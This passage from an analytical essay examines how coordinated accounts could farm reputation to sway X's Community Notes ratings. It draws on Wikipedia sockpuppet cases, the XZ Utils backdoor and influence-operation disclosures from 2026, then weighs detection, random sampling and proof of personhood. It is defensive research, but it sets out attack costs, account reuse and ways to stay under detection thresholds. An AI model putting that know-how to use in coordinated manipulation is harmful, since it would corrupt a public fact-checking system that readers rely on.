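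The 22,000 edits may have taken less work than it seems. One commenter on the article estimated more than 700 hours, at two minutes per edit. Another replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that 84% of those were automated. That left 1,429 ordinary article edits, or about 48 hours of work. The lower estimate leaves out the account's reports and discussions, so the real figure is probably in between.

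An earlier account, Wifione, was active from 2009 and became an administrator in 2010. Unlike Eostrix, it got to use the position. Andreas Kolbe, an experienced editor quoted by Newsweek, remembered Wifione as unfailingly polite and willing to do dull administrative chores. Wifione also watched over the article on the Indian Institute of Planning and Management, an unaccredited business school that charged students up to $15,000. Wifione removed links to press investigations of the school, and false claims appeared in the article that a publisher critical of the school had lost libel cases.

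The school reported revenue of about $39 million in 2010, and after the bad press its Wikipedia page became its main way of attracting students. Mahesh Peri, the publisher in those libel cases, told Newsweek that Wikipedia had harmed perhaps 15,000 students by letting this continue. His estimate is rough, since nobody can say how many students enrolled because of the article, and his long legal fight with the school made him an interested party.

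Wifione lasted so long because its individual edits didn't reveal the manipulation. Roger Davies, a former member of the Arbitration Committee, said the pattern became visible only when people looked at many years of edits together. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2015) reported that Wifione had already resigned as an administrator by the time the committee was voting on a ban in February 2015. The committee believed the operator had at one time run more than 60 sockpuppets. Newsweek found no conclusive proof that the school or its dean was behind them.

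*Admin bewilderingly unmasks self as sockpuppet of other admin* (Bri and JPxG, 2023) reports that after the ban, the same person opened another account in late 2015 and later renamed it Lourdes. The account's bid for adminship failed in 2017 but succeeded in 2018 by 207 votes to 3, and the operator then used it for 2,282 administrative actions. The more than two years of ordinary editing were the dues for a new name, in Friedman and Resnick's sense.

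In November 2023 another editor accused Lourdes of pressuring people over their votes in someone else's administrator election. The complaint had nothing to do with Wifione, but Lourdes responded by admitting to being Wifione and then blocked their own account. Bri and JPxG could not explain what the operator had wanted from years of mostly productive work. Without the confession, the committee might have treated the case as ordinary bullying by an administrator.

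### The Chinese Wikipedia bans

In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that owns Wikipedia, banned seven users of the Chinese-language edition and removed the administrator rights of twelve more. Hong Kong Free Press reported that another twelve received warnings about canvassing in administrator elections. The Foundation had been investigating members of Wikimedians of Mainland China, a club of nearly 300 editors that it did not officially recognise. The club dated from 2017, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans seven Chinese users citing "security risk"* (2021), so it had been active for about four years.

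Maggie Dennis, a vice-president of the Foundation, described the problem as "infiltration" of elected bodies and of positions with access to users' personal information. In BBC News' *Wikipedia blames pro-China infiltration for bans*, she said that the investigation had taken nearly a year and that one aim of the infiltrators was to control content. She also said she had no information that would lead her to blame the Chinese state.

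Dennis said some of those involved had won their communities' trust to gain access. She also worried that outsiders could threaten or extort honest insiders because those insiders already held trusted positions. X's checks on an account's age and past ratings would do little to stop this, because the attacker would be using a record that an honest person had built up over years.

The Foundation said some users had been physically harmed but gave no details. It believed nobody had misused personal data. In July, Hong Kong Free Press had reported that a member of the club's chat group suggested reporting Hong Kong editors to the city's national security police. The Foundation's disinformation team was involved in the investigation, and had banned an administrator of Croatian Wikipedia that June.

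The club replied that the accusations lacked evidence and that its members had no chance to respond before the bans. One of the administrators who lost their rights told The Signpost (2021) that the Foundation had refused to give reasons or accept an appeal. Kwong, a Hong Kong editor who had fought pro-Beijing editors over articles on the protests, thought his opponents were sincere. In Global Voices' *A veteran Hong Kong Wikipedia editor* (2021), he blamed Chinese censorship for keeping other mainland voices out of the debate.

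If Kwong is right about most of these editors, a state could bias a community's votes without running any accounts in it. People who have seen the same censored news may vote alike without instructions, and their voting records would look much like those of a coordinated group. The Foundation may have had private evidence that distinguished the two, but outsiders can't check it.

### XZ Utils

The clearest case of someone building trust for years and then abusing it comes from open-source software, where volunteers often maintain code that large companies depend on. Lasse Collin, working largely alone and without pay, maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems.

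An account named Jia Tan sent the project its first small improvement in October 2021 and kept contributing. In the spring of 2022, several other accounts with almost no history elsewhere began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urging him to bring in another maintainer. Many researchers think these accounts belonged to the same operation, though nobody has proved it. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new versions.

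In February 2024, after 28 months of mostly ordinary work, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor hidden in files disguised as test data. The backdoor affected SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. Anyone with a certain secret key could have used it to run commands on the affected machines.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while testing unrelated software, when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers ran. No public evidence shows that anyone used it.

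The operator remains unknown. Many security experts suspect a state, but they infer this from the skill and patience involved in the attack.

An attacker on X needs a group, because even the most trusted rater has one vote per note. In the XZ Utils attack, Jia Tan needed to win over only one overworked person, who could then hand over control of the whole project. The backdoor was also evidence of bad intent that any programmer could examine after Freund's discovery, whereas a misleading vote on a note looks the same whether the rater is an attacker or an honest person who got it wrong.

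### The disclosures of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes cartoons showing data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X named no accounts or operators. It also didn't say why it linked the accounts to China, how many people saw the posts, or what the other accounts were doing.

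TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the posts in a database of suspended accounts by searching for an unusual hashtag from X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 accounts had received no engagement, and each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's August announcement therefore seems to have concerned a campaign that had ended seven months earlier.

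In June, OpenAI had already described what appears to be the same campaign. Its report, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), attributes the campaign to people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. This is more specific than X's attribution, but it doesn't establish who ordered the posts.

The operators had also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which OpenAI could read. The reports listed persistent, credible accounts among the operators' goals, and one described a plan to build trustworthy personas on Facebook by posting about everyday life. These plans amount to reputation farming, though for accounts that post rather than rate. Linvill's findings suggest that the accounts on X fell far short of that goal.

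Elon Musk, who owns X, has other companies that depend on data centres, and OpenAI's business depends on them too. According to TNW, Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with an interest in building them. Linvill's check supports the claim that the campaign existed, but also shows the campaign can't explain much of the American opposition to data centres. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

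Low reach is common in such campaigns. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes six networks that Twitter linked to China and Iran before the 2022 midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% received no likes. She warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the other August disclosure, describes a slower operation in which ChatGPT accounts, very probably run from Russia, promoted the International Burke Institute. This supposed research institute had a website dating from February 2025, an address in Israel and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site credited to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

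The institute borrowed most of its credibility from real people. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works. None of them had heard of the institute. A rater on X can't borrow reputation for a new account this way, because X calculates reputation from the account's own ratings.

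After 18 months the institute's reach was still small. Its social media posts typically received few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators' use of ChatGPT exposed them, because OpenAI noticed the promotional posts and traced them to the website. OpenAI did not name a Russian agency and couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed press coverage of the findings.

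### Whether any of these accounts rated notes

None of these disclosures mentions rating Community Notes. That is weak evidence that the accounts never did so, because the companies were describing posts and may not have looked at ratings. OpenAI, for example, can see what people ask ChatGPT to write but not how they vote on X. Outsiders would also struggle to check, because X's public data list ratings under aliases such as Zesty Walnut Grackle, which only X can readily match to suspended accounts.

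The accounts in Linvill's sample probably had no influence on notes. X seems to have suspended them almost as soon as they started posting, so they would have met its six-month age rule only if they had sat idle first, and Linvill's published findings don't include their ages. Nobody outside X has useful information about the other 199,800 accounts. Even if nearly all of them were crude spam accounts, ten good ones would be enough for the attack that Selvam and colleagues simulated.

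One study, *Hijacking Community Notes* (ActiveFence, 2025), connects a state-linked campaign to Community Notes. ActiveFence, which sells tools for detecting online manipulation, examined 2,018 posts promoting articles from Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda websites. It reports that 156 of the posts had notes, that 12% of the notes supported Pravda's content, and that 58% of the supportive notes showed signs of coordination or deception. That is about 19 supportive notes, of which about 11 were suspicious.

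Some of the signs are also unconvincing. ActiveFence treats the letters "NNN" as a placeholder left over from a template, but contributors commonly use them to mean "No Note Needed". Honest contributors may also paste the same text under several posts that make the same claim. Other signs, such as links to several propaganda sites, are more suspicious, but ActiveFence doesn't report how many notes showed each sign.

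ActiveFence provides no data on who rated the notes or whether their authors had built up any reputation. The study is therefore weak evidence that someone tried to use notes to support Russian propaganda, and no evidence of reputation farming.

### No proven case in a bridging system

There is no publicly proven case of a state farming rater reputation for months in a bridging system. Each known case has only some of the features of such a campaign.

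| Case | Trust built over months or years | State control proved | Accounts rated notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eostrix, Wifione and Lourdes | Yes | No | No, Wikipedia only |
| Chinese Wikipedia group | Yes | No | No, Wikipedia only |
| XZ Utils | Yes | No | No, software only |
| Chinese accounts reported by X | Planned, but not shown | No | Unknown |
| Russia-linked institute | 18 months, mostly with borrowed names | No | Unknown |
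| Notes on Pravda posts | Not shown | No, only a link between the websites and the state | Unknown, though their authors wrote notes |
| Five accounts in the British election | Not shown | No | Yes |

The British accounts come closest in method, but their operator is unknown and they may not have needed much reputation. The XZ Utils attacker showed the most comparable patience, doing more than two years of useful work for a single opportunity. That makes a slow attack on a rating system more plausible, but the opportunity was access to a huge number of servers. Keeping a correction off a politician's post is worth much less, so an attacker might not be willing to wait as long.

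States may also have had little reason to try. A group that only wants to block notes can often do so with ordinary partisan accounts. DiResta describes most Chinese operations of the past seven years as mediocre content that was posted widely and got no engagement. Such operators probably wouldn't spend six months rating scam warnings, although the same states might have more careful teams that nobody has caught.

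### Why successful campaigns would be missing

Researchers can only study campaigns that somebody has discovered, and people discovered several of these largely by luck. Freund was measuring something else when he found the backdoor, and Lourdes confessed during an unrelated dispute. Tonda Vejvancicky, a veteran Wikipedia editor, told Newsweek that there could be many more cases like Wifione's, because often nobody notices or cares.

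Known cases can also make sleeper accounts look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose 100 accounts start on the same day and each has a 2% chance of exposure every month. After two years, about 38 have been exposed, at an average age of just under a year. Someone studying only those 38 might conclude that sleepers rarely last long, but the full hundred will last 50 months on average. Lourdes remained undetected for eight years. Community Notes has existed for less than six, so an account that joined on the first day of its pilot and lasted as long as Lourdes would still be active.

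A successful attack on a rating system would leave little evidence. If a group blocks an accurate note, the note stays pending, like most others, and if it gets a misleading note displayed, that note carries the same label as any other that passed. The operator can then stop using the accounts, which will look like those of volunteers who lost interest. Wifione had to keep removing criticism for years, which gave other editors many chances to notice, but an attacker targeting a single election could finish within weeks.

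For a case to become public, someone at X would probably have to notice the accounts, connect them to an operator and decide to publish the findings. Until a few years ago, outside researchers helped with this. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024, often using data from the platforms. The observatory closed under political pressure. DiResta describes X's announcement in August 2026 as the company's first public takedown in years. Community Notes grew most during that gap.

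The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that no such campaigns have occurred if they rarely become public. Suppose ten states had each run one. If each campaign had a 50% chance of exposure, the chance that all ten remained secret would be about 1 in 1,000. If each had a 5% chance, it would be about 60%. Nobody knows the real exposure rate for Community Notes, but it is probably closer to 5% than to 50%, because there have been few public investigations and votes are difficult to link to an operator.

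## Detecting coordinated raters over long periods

An operator can make each account in a group look honest, but the accounts still have to vote together on the target. Detectors therefore compare accounts with one another, looking for those that rate the same notes in the same direction and at similar times more often than would be expected by chance.

### More overlap than chance allows

Suppose there are 10,000 notes, and two accounts each rate 100 of them at random. Each note that one account rates has a 1% chance of being among the other's 100, so the two should share about one note. The chance that they share 20 is less than one in a billion billion. X's 1.3 million raters form about 845 billion pairs, so a search through all of them would almost certainly find no pair that shares 20 notes by chance.

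Smaller overlaps are harder to interpret. Two random accounts have only a 0.3% chance of sharing five or more notes, but among 845 billion pairs, about 2.7 billion would do so by chance. A detector that checks every pair therefore needs a high threshold, and will miss pairs that have voted together only a few times.

Real raters also don't choose notes at random. Suppose each account makes half of its ratings on the 200 most visible notes and spreads the rest over the other 9,800. Two such accounts will share about 13 notes on average, and a little under 1% of pairs will share 20 or more. If both also follow the same subject and make their other 50 ratings on the same 500 notes, the average rises to between 17 and 18, and about one pair in four will share at least 20 with no coordination.

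Shared interests have a large effect on X. Using a sample of notes on political accounts, Nudo and colleagues estimated how many different authors' posts a typical rater deals with. The number levelled off at about 428, compared with 970 when they randomly shuffled the authors.

The direction of votes helps reveal coordination only on notes where honest raters would disagree. Given the overall mix of ratings on X, two unrelated raters would match on a note about half the time, so their chance of matching on all 20 shared notes is about one in a million. But two people with similar politics who agree on 90% of notes would match on all 20 about 12% of the time. Similar timing is also ambiguous evidence, because X's notifications and its feed of notes needing ratings can send many honest contributors to the same note at once.

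### What X's safeguards catch and miss

X's correlated-rater detection searches for this kind of overlap. In May 2025, X extended it to cover coordination between note writers and raters. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) quotes X's statement that ratings with anomalous correlations no longer help notes reach helpful status. According to Selvam and colleagues, X may drop such ratings, or recalculate scores without them to find notes whose scores change a lot. Social Media Today took the update to mean that X counts coordinated ratings as if they came from one user, although the statement doesn't say so. A group that X detects would lose most of its power to promote notes under any of these methods.

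Every note with ten ratings has some set of ten raters, so it is unremarkable for ten accounts to rate one note together. If the same ten accounts also rate a second, third and fourth note, coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation.

X says the detection uses only public data, so it leaves out phone numbers, devices and IP addresses, which might link accounts whose ratings look unrelated. X could still use that information to suspend accounts, since its rules prohibit coordinated manipulation.

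X rescores notes without the most active 0.1% of raters, which is about 1,300 people if the percentage is of everyone who has ever rated. This catches notes that depend on a few very active accounts, but it misses groups whose accounts have ordinary levels of activity.

Requiring at least four "helpful" votes from each side stops one-sided notes, but Selvam and colleagues estimate that attackers with accounts already on both sides need at most a small fixed number of extra votes to meet this requirement. The requirement also depends only on which side of zero a rater is on, so an almost neutral account counts as much as a strong partisan.

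Another safeguard is a statistical model that predicts whether a note will lose its helpful status. It addresses the frequent reversals that Chuai and colleagues found. X's documentation from March 2025 lists what the model considers:

- how the votes divide among raters above +0.3, below −0.3 and in between
- which tags raters have attached to the note
- how contributors have rated other notes on the same post
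- whether the ratings arrived in bursts

X holds every note for at least 30 minutes before displaying it, and for up to three hours if the model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. X tuned the model to extend the wait for no more than 60% of the notes that eventually keep that status. A burst of ratings from a brigade can help trigger the longer wait.

A slow group produces fewer warning signs. The accounts that Selvam and colleagues simulated reached viewpoints of −0.4 and +0.4, so their votes would look like support from both outer groups, and ten votes need not arrive in a burst. X also trained the model on whether notes kept their status, not on whether anyone had manipulated them. A note that stayed up after a successful attack would therefore have served as a training example of a stable note. The model can only delay a note, and X displays it if it still meets the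 scoring rules after three hours.

These safeguards mostly protect readers from notes with false support. Rescoring, the minimum from both sides and the prediction model can each hold a note back, but none of them can restore a good note that a small group has voted down. Correlated-rater detection could restore one if X dropped the hostile votes, but X's statement mentions only ratings that help notes reach helpful status. Population sampling, X's newer check against the votes of randomly chosen contributors, can also only block notes from display.

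### How well detectors cope with new behaviour

X doesn't seem to have published how many coordinated raters its safeguards catch. Most measurements of detection come from research on accounts that post rather than rate. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested detectors on 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter disclosed between 2018 and 2021. They scored the detectors by F1, which falls when a detector misses campaign accounts or flags ordinary ones. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 on their tests.

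| What the detector uses | Familiar campaigns | Campaigns by an unfamiliar actor | Simulated accounts trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of each account's posts | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Similarities between accounts | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Similarities between accounts, plus text | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Tian and Rizoiu's detector, trained against adaptive accounts | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

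The simulated accounts began by copying the posting habits of real campaigns. They then learned by trial and error which emotions, timing and types of post helped them avoid detection. A detector trained only on old campaigns missed 43% of adaptive accounts, while one also trained against such accounts missed 15%, with slightly fewer false alarms. When Tian and Rizoiu froze this improved detector and let new accounts practise against it, those accounts eventually escaped 18% to 23% of the time.

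Comparing accounts worked better than judging each by its text, which is encouraging for X because its detection also relies on comparisons. But even the comparisons scored about a third lower against the accounts trained to evade detection. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding and Han, 2026) reports a score of 0.873 for a detector that tests whether one account's activity seems to cause another's. The drops in the table are a reason to doubt that such a score would hold once operators adapt.

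Slow raters may be harder to catch than the accounts in these tests. Simulated accounts that tried to attract reactions became easier to detect because they learned the rapid, emotional retweeting that had exposed earlier campaigns. A rating account needs no audience, so its operator has no reason to behave this way. Ratings also give a detector less information than posts do, little more than the choice of note, the vote, its tags and its timing. Tian and Rizoiu could draw on thousands of confirmed campaign accounts from Twitter's archives, but no comparable public collection of coordinated raters seems to exist.

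A detector could instead look for changes in an account's behaviour. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) finds that ordinary accounts change moderately over time. Some automated accounts hardly change, while others change drastically, possibly because an operator has given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign also tend to change in similar ways. Ten sleeper accounts that all switched from rating scam warnings to rating one candidate's posts in the same week might therefore stand out, even if each had an excellent record. But elections also change what honest people rate, so a detector would have to distinguish these accounts from thousands of contributors who became interested in politics that week.

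Checking each rater's record separately catches a different kind of attacker, one with a poor record. Goyal and colleagues took real ratings from X and replaced those of up to 100,000 raters with partisan, random or uniformly positive votes. Their method, which weights raters by their records, gave a randomly chosen honest rater more weight than a randomly chosen corrupted one about 96% of the time. It did worse against coordinated groups, which suggests that it helps less when attackers have good records. In that case, the only useful evidence against an account may be its agreement with the rest of its group.

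### Honest groups that look coordinated

Honest people also coordinate. In *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, Axelrod and Paolillo (2025) analysed 1.66 million retweets by 73,097 users during election week. They compared each user's retweets with those of the three most similar users. An ordinary significance test would have classed almost everyone as coordinated, even with a very strict cut-off. The similarities formed two groups, one weak and one strong, so the researchers examined only the strong ones, which left about 2,300 candidates for coordination.

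More than half of these candidates, 1,212 users, were fans promoting the South Korean band BTS, many of them by voting in music awards that counted posts on Twitter. Others were campaigning for Taylor Swift. The method correctly detected that these people were acting together, but they did so openly and had little to do with the election. *MoltGraph* (2026), which studies coordination on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, likewise treats coordination as a pattern that can be harmless or hostile depending on context.

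BTS fans also organise on Community Notes. In *Guide to Community Notes Rating*, the fan account @BTScommnotes urges fans to rate notes as soon as they appear and to recruit raters with varied backgrounds, and recommends rating notes on many subjects besides BTS and engaging with people of different political views. X would want much of this from any contributor. But fans who follow the guide will rate the same notes in the same direction within a short time, much as a group of false accounts would.

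There is still a case for discounting the votes of fans who follow one appeal, because bridging relies on independent judgements. But a false rumour about a band may interest hardly anyone except its fans. If X counted all of them as one person, an accurate correction might never get enough ratings to appear.

False alarms also become a bigger problem when attackers are rare. Tian and Rizoiu's best detector missed 15% of campaign accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary users. If X used a detector with those error rates, and 1,300 of its 1.3 million raters belonged to hostile groups, it would catch 1,105 attackers and flag about 130,000 honest raters. More than 99% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. The real proportion might be lower, because Tian and Rizoiu deliberately tested their detector on ordinary users who resembled the campaign accounts in topic and activity. But even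 with a false-alarm rate of 1%, honest raters would outnumber attackers among the flagged accounts by almost twelve to one.

A stricter threshold would protect more honest people but let more attackers through. The harm from a mistake also depends on what X does with a flagged account. An honest rater would lose little if X recalculated one note without their vote, but would lose the account if X suspended it. Weak evidence can therefore justify excluding a vote but not suspending an account.

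Limiting very active raters has a similar drawback. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping how much any person can rate, or giving the busiest raters less weight. In their political sample, the most active tenth of raters leaned Republican, so either change could reduce one party's influence more than the other's, even if X applied it equally to everyone.

### Open code and data

X publishes its code and ratings, which helps both the people looking for weaknesses and the people exploiting them. The strongest evidence for openness is what outsiders have found. The public ratings let Selvam and colleagues test synthetic consensus on real data, and X added a countermeasure before they published the attack. The public code let Truong and colleagues run the actual scoring system on simulated raters. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* exposed the five accounts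 in the British election, and X didn't respond to its request for comment. If the ratings had been secret, the public would have had to rely on X to find and report that group.

Openness also lets people check X itself. A hidden detector could remove the votes of genuine critics as well as fake accounts, and nobody outside the company could tell. In its May 2025 statement, X contrasted its approach with systems that use private data or secretly restrict accounts.

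Publishing the Community Notes data and algorithm may also have forced X to build a sturdier system. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter, who helped build the program, explains that this openness meant the team couldn't simply add up the ratings. A system that depends on secrecy can fail suddenly when somebody leaks the rules or works them out.

The case against openness is that an attacker can study the defences before taking any risk. Researchers who study detection often assume the attacker can't do this. In *MoltGraph*, for example, the attacker doesn't know the full detection method and has to learn from what the platform visibly does, such as removing a post. On X, an attacker can rerun the published calculation. Selvam and colleagues say that X can't make note scores meaningfully harder to predict without giving up some of its transparency. X's developer terms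 forbid outsiders from training models on the text of notes, but an attacker already breaking X's rules has little reason to obey them.

Keeping the ratings and main formula secret would probably hinder researchers more than a patient attacker. An attacker could still learn by voting and watching which notes appeared, and accounts, the largest expense, would cost the same. Researchers would lose the rating histories on which nearly all their findings depend. There is a stronger case for hiding the exact thresholds used to detect correlated raters, since an attacker who knows them can stay just below them. X could withhold those thresholds and still publish the ratings and the main formula, but outsiders would be less able to check whether it was wrongly discarding honest votes.

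### Reused accounts and accounts used once

Detection works better the longer an operator uses the same accounts. In the earlier example, ten accounts each rate 100 notes to establish a viewpoint and then vote together on fifty targets. After the first target, any two of them share about two notes, as would about a quarter of the random pairs in the 10,000-note example. After the fiftieth, they share about 51 of their 150 ratings. Selvam and colleagues expect that hiding this pattern for long would require more sophisticated voting and possibly more accounts.

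X also keeps old ratings in its public data, so a better detector could find a group years after it acted, as happened with Wifione on Wikipedia. But late discovery mainly prevents future attacks, because by then the note's status is locked and people have already read it.

An operator can avoid leaving this evidence by using each group of accounts only once. At the earlier prices, targeting fifty notes this way would take 500 accounts and cost about $11,500, compared with $345 for reusing ten accounts. The operator would also need 500 phone numbers, and X would have far more chances to notice something wrong during the accounts' six-month wait. The detector therefore raises the cost of a long campaign more than thirtyfold even if it never catches anyone, provided operators believe it would catch reused accounts.

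A well-funded political campaign could still afford $11,500, and someone interested in a single note would pay only about $230 and leave just one joint vote as evidence. Unlike the influence limiter, correlated-rater detection does not limit the damage a group can do before X detects it. It is a reasonable long-term defence against operators who keep reusing the same accounts, but a poor one against a group that votes together only once.

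## Random selection of raters and proof of personhood

Random selection works without identifying the attacker. If X picks a note's raters at random, an operator can't have ten prepared accounts rate a note of their choice, however innocent each account looks. Random selection therefore helps even against a group that votes together only once.

### How X checks a note against a sample

X asks contributors to rate particular notes through notifications and a feed. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, a documentation page from 2024, describes the feed as a tab with ten posts whose notes need more ratings. X designed it to bring in raters with varied perspectives.

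Population sampling uses the ratings that X asked for to check the ratings as a whole. According to Selvam and colleagues, X calculates the note score from all ratings and again from only the solicited ones. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't give the note helpful status. The paper doesn't say how much is too much, so suppose the check has these settings:

- It applies once a note has at least eight sampled ratings, including two from each side of the viewpoint line.
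- It holds the note back if the sampled score is at most 0.30 and also more than 0.15 below the ordinary score.

The first threshold spares notes that the sampled raters like reasonably well. The second allows for chance differences between a small sample and a larger crowd.

Suppose ten false votes lift a note's ordinary score to 0.42. X has also asked four people from each side to rate it, and half of the eight find it helpful. With the same penalties as in the earlier examples, the sampled score is 0.14, so X holds the note back.

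If ratings made through the tab count as solicited, the sample may be less random than a lottery. Contributors choose among ten posts, and people who open the tab often are more likely to be sampled.

### Why 1% sampling could mean 100 times the accounts

Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1% of raters would multiply the number of accounts an attacker needs by 100. They chose 1% as an illustration and don't give X's real rate.

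The estimate holds under a strict rule that only selected accounts can vote on a note. An operator who needs ten votes, and whose accounts each have a 1% chance of selection, needs 1,000 accounts to have ten selected on average. At $3 per account, the monthly cost rises from $30 to $3,000. With 1,000 accounts, X would select ten or more only 54% of the time. For a 95% chance, the operator would need about 1,570 accounts.

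A strict rule would also reduce the savings from reusing accounts. Keeping 1,000 accounts for nine months costs $27,000, or $540 a note for fifty notes, compared with $5.40 when the operator could use the same ten accounts every time. However, the rule would make correlated raters harder to detect, because any two of the 1,000 accounts would both receive a given note only once in 10,000 draws, and hardly any pair would vote together twice.

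X chose a looser rule to avoid losing ratings. Everyone can still vote on any note, and the sample can only stop a note from appearing. The attacker therefore has to get a note through the ordinary calculation and then needs a favourable sample. The number of accounts required depends on the size of the whole pool, so the factor of 100 doesn't apply directly.

### The odds of filling a sample

Suppose X draws eight raters at random and all of them answer. An attacker who controls 1% of the pool has a 0.01 chance of filling any given place. The chance of filling exactly five places is 56 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99³, because there are 56 ways to choose five places out of eight. Adding the much smaller chances of filling six, seven or eight places gives a chance of about 5 in a billion of filling at least five.

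The table gives the odds for larger shares, with the number of accounts the attacker would have to add to X's 1.3 million raters.

| Attacker's share of the pool | Accounts needed | Chance of filling five or more of eight places |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,000 | 5 in a billion |
| 5% | 68,000 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 10% | 144,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 20% | 325,000 | 1 in 96 |

Even five places in the sample might not be enough for the attacker. In a sample with four raters on each side, five "helpful" votes give a score of 0.25 and six give 0.36, so the attacker would still need one of the three honest raters to vote "helpful".

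But the attacker may not need any places in the sample if honest raters are divided. Suppose half the contributors on each side like a note. Six or more of eight sampled raters will approve it by chance about 14% of the time. An operator with ten accounts could push such a note past the ordinary threshold and have that chance of the sampled raters approving it. With twenty sampled raters, the chance falls to about 6%. Sampling works much better on a note that splits contributors along party lines, because the four raters from the opposing side will nearly always reject it.

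The choice of raters affects accuracy even without an attacker. Truong and colleagues found in simulations that the algorithm made fewer errors of both kinds when raters tended to choose notes from the opposite side. A random sample can't reproduce this tendency, but it prevents supporters from choosing to rate mainly their own side's notes.

### Notes the sample doesn't protect

Under these settings, X can't check a note until it has eight sampled ratings. A note needs only about ten ratings to appear, and some of those will come from people who found the note themselves, so they won't count toward the eight. If X had solicited half of all ratings, a note with ten would have at least eight sampled ones only 5% of the time, compared with 87% for a note with twenty. So the check is least likely to cover notes with few ratings, where a few false votes matter most.

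Requiring two raters from each side leaves out more notes. If people from one side supply only a fifth of the answers on a subject, about half of eight-person samples will include fewer than two of them. X could hold a note until its sample was complete, but corrections would then appear later, when fewer people were reading the post.

The pool also includes sleeper accounts, whose operator can make them answer every request. If an attacker holds 1% of the pool and always answers, while only one honest person in ten does, the attacker supplies about 9% of the answers. Its chance of filling five places then rises from 5 in a billion to about 1 in 3,500. X therefore needs high response rates as well as a fair draw.

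Unequal participation makes high response rates unlikely. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 10% of raters cast 61.5% of all ratings. They also warn that the algorithm has too little information about occasional raters to estimate their viewpoints reliably. A sample that includes less active raters is more representative, but X's estimates of its members' viewpoints are then less reliable.

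The check's most serious gap is that it only stops false promotion. If a small group votes down a good note, X's rule does nothing, even if everyone in the sample liked the note. A favourable sample could not have restored the notes that lost their helpful status after Shadow of Ezra's Telegram appeals.

X could also add the reverse rule, which would display a note if its sampled score is high and well above its ordinary score. In the earlier example of blocking, seven hostile votes lowered a unanimously popular note's score to 0.386. A sample of eight honest raters would still give it 0.57, so this rule would restore it. However, eight people could then publish a note against everyone else's wishes. A larger sample would reduce that risk but require more requests and add more delay.

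Meta lets a post's author request another review of a published note, and says that different contributors will have the chance to review it. If they agree that the note isn't helpful, Meta takes it down. Meta doesn't say how it chooses these contributors, and its page describes no similar review for a helpful note that was never published.

### Proving that each account is one person

Random selection works only as long as the attacker holds a small share of the rater pool, and the attacker can increase that share by opening more accounts. Proof of personhood tries to prevent this by linking each account to a different person. Much of the work on it comes from blockchain communities, where voting power often depends on computing power or money. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) argues that these communities need a way to recognise unique people before they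 can give each person one vote.

X's phone check is weak proof of personhood. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that phone numbers aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. X requires numbers to come from a trusted carrier, which makes them harder to collect, but someone can still pay for several. Meta lets Facebook Pages sign up as contributors, even though a Page can represent a business.

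A government identity document is harder to duplicate, but online checks can be fooled. Adler and colleagues note that AI can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people with their passports.

The companies that check identity documents also collect large amounts of private data. *Bank ID vendor traced to a dark web license sale* (Pape, 2026) reports that the security site KrebsOnSecurity traced 153 million licence scans to IDScan.net. The company confirmed a breach after 170 million identity documents went on sale, according to *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (McConvey, 2026). People who rate political notes under an alias would have more to fear from a leak that revealed which account was theirs.

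Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials to separate proving that someone is a person from revealing who they are. The process has four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government agency, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. The check relies at some stage on evidence from the physical world, such as a visit in person or a passport.
2. The person stores the credential on a phone or another device.
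3. To open an account on a website, the device proves that it holds a valid credential not yet used there, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The holder periodically confirms that they still control the credential, which limits theft and lending.

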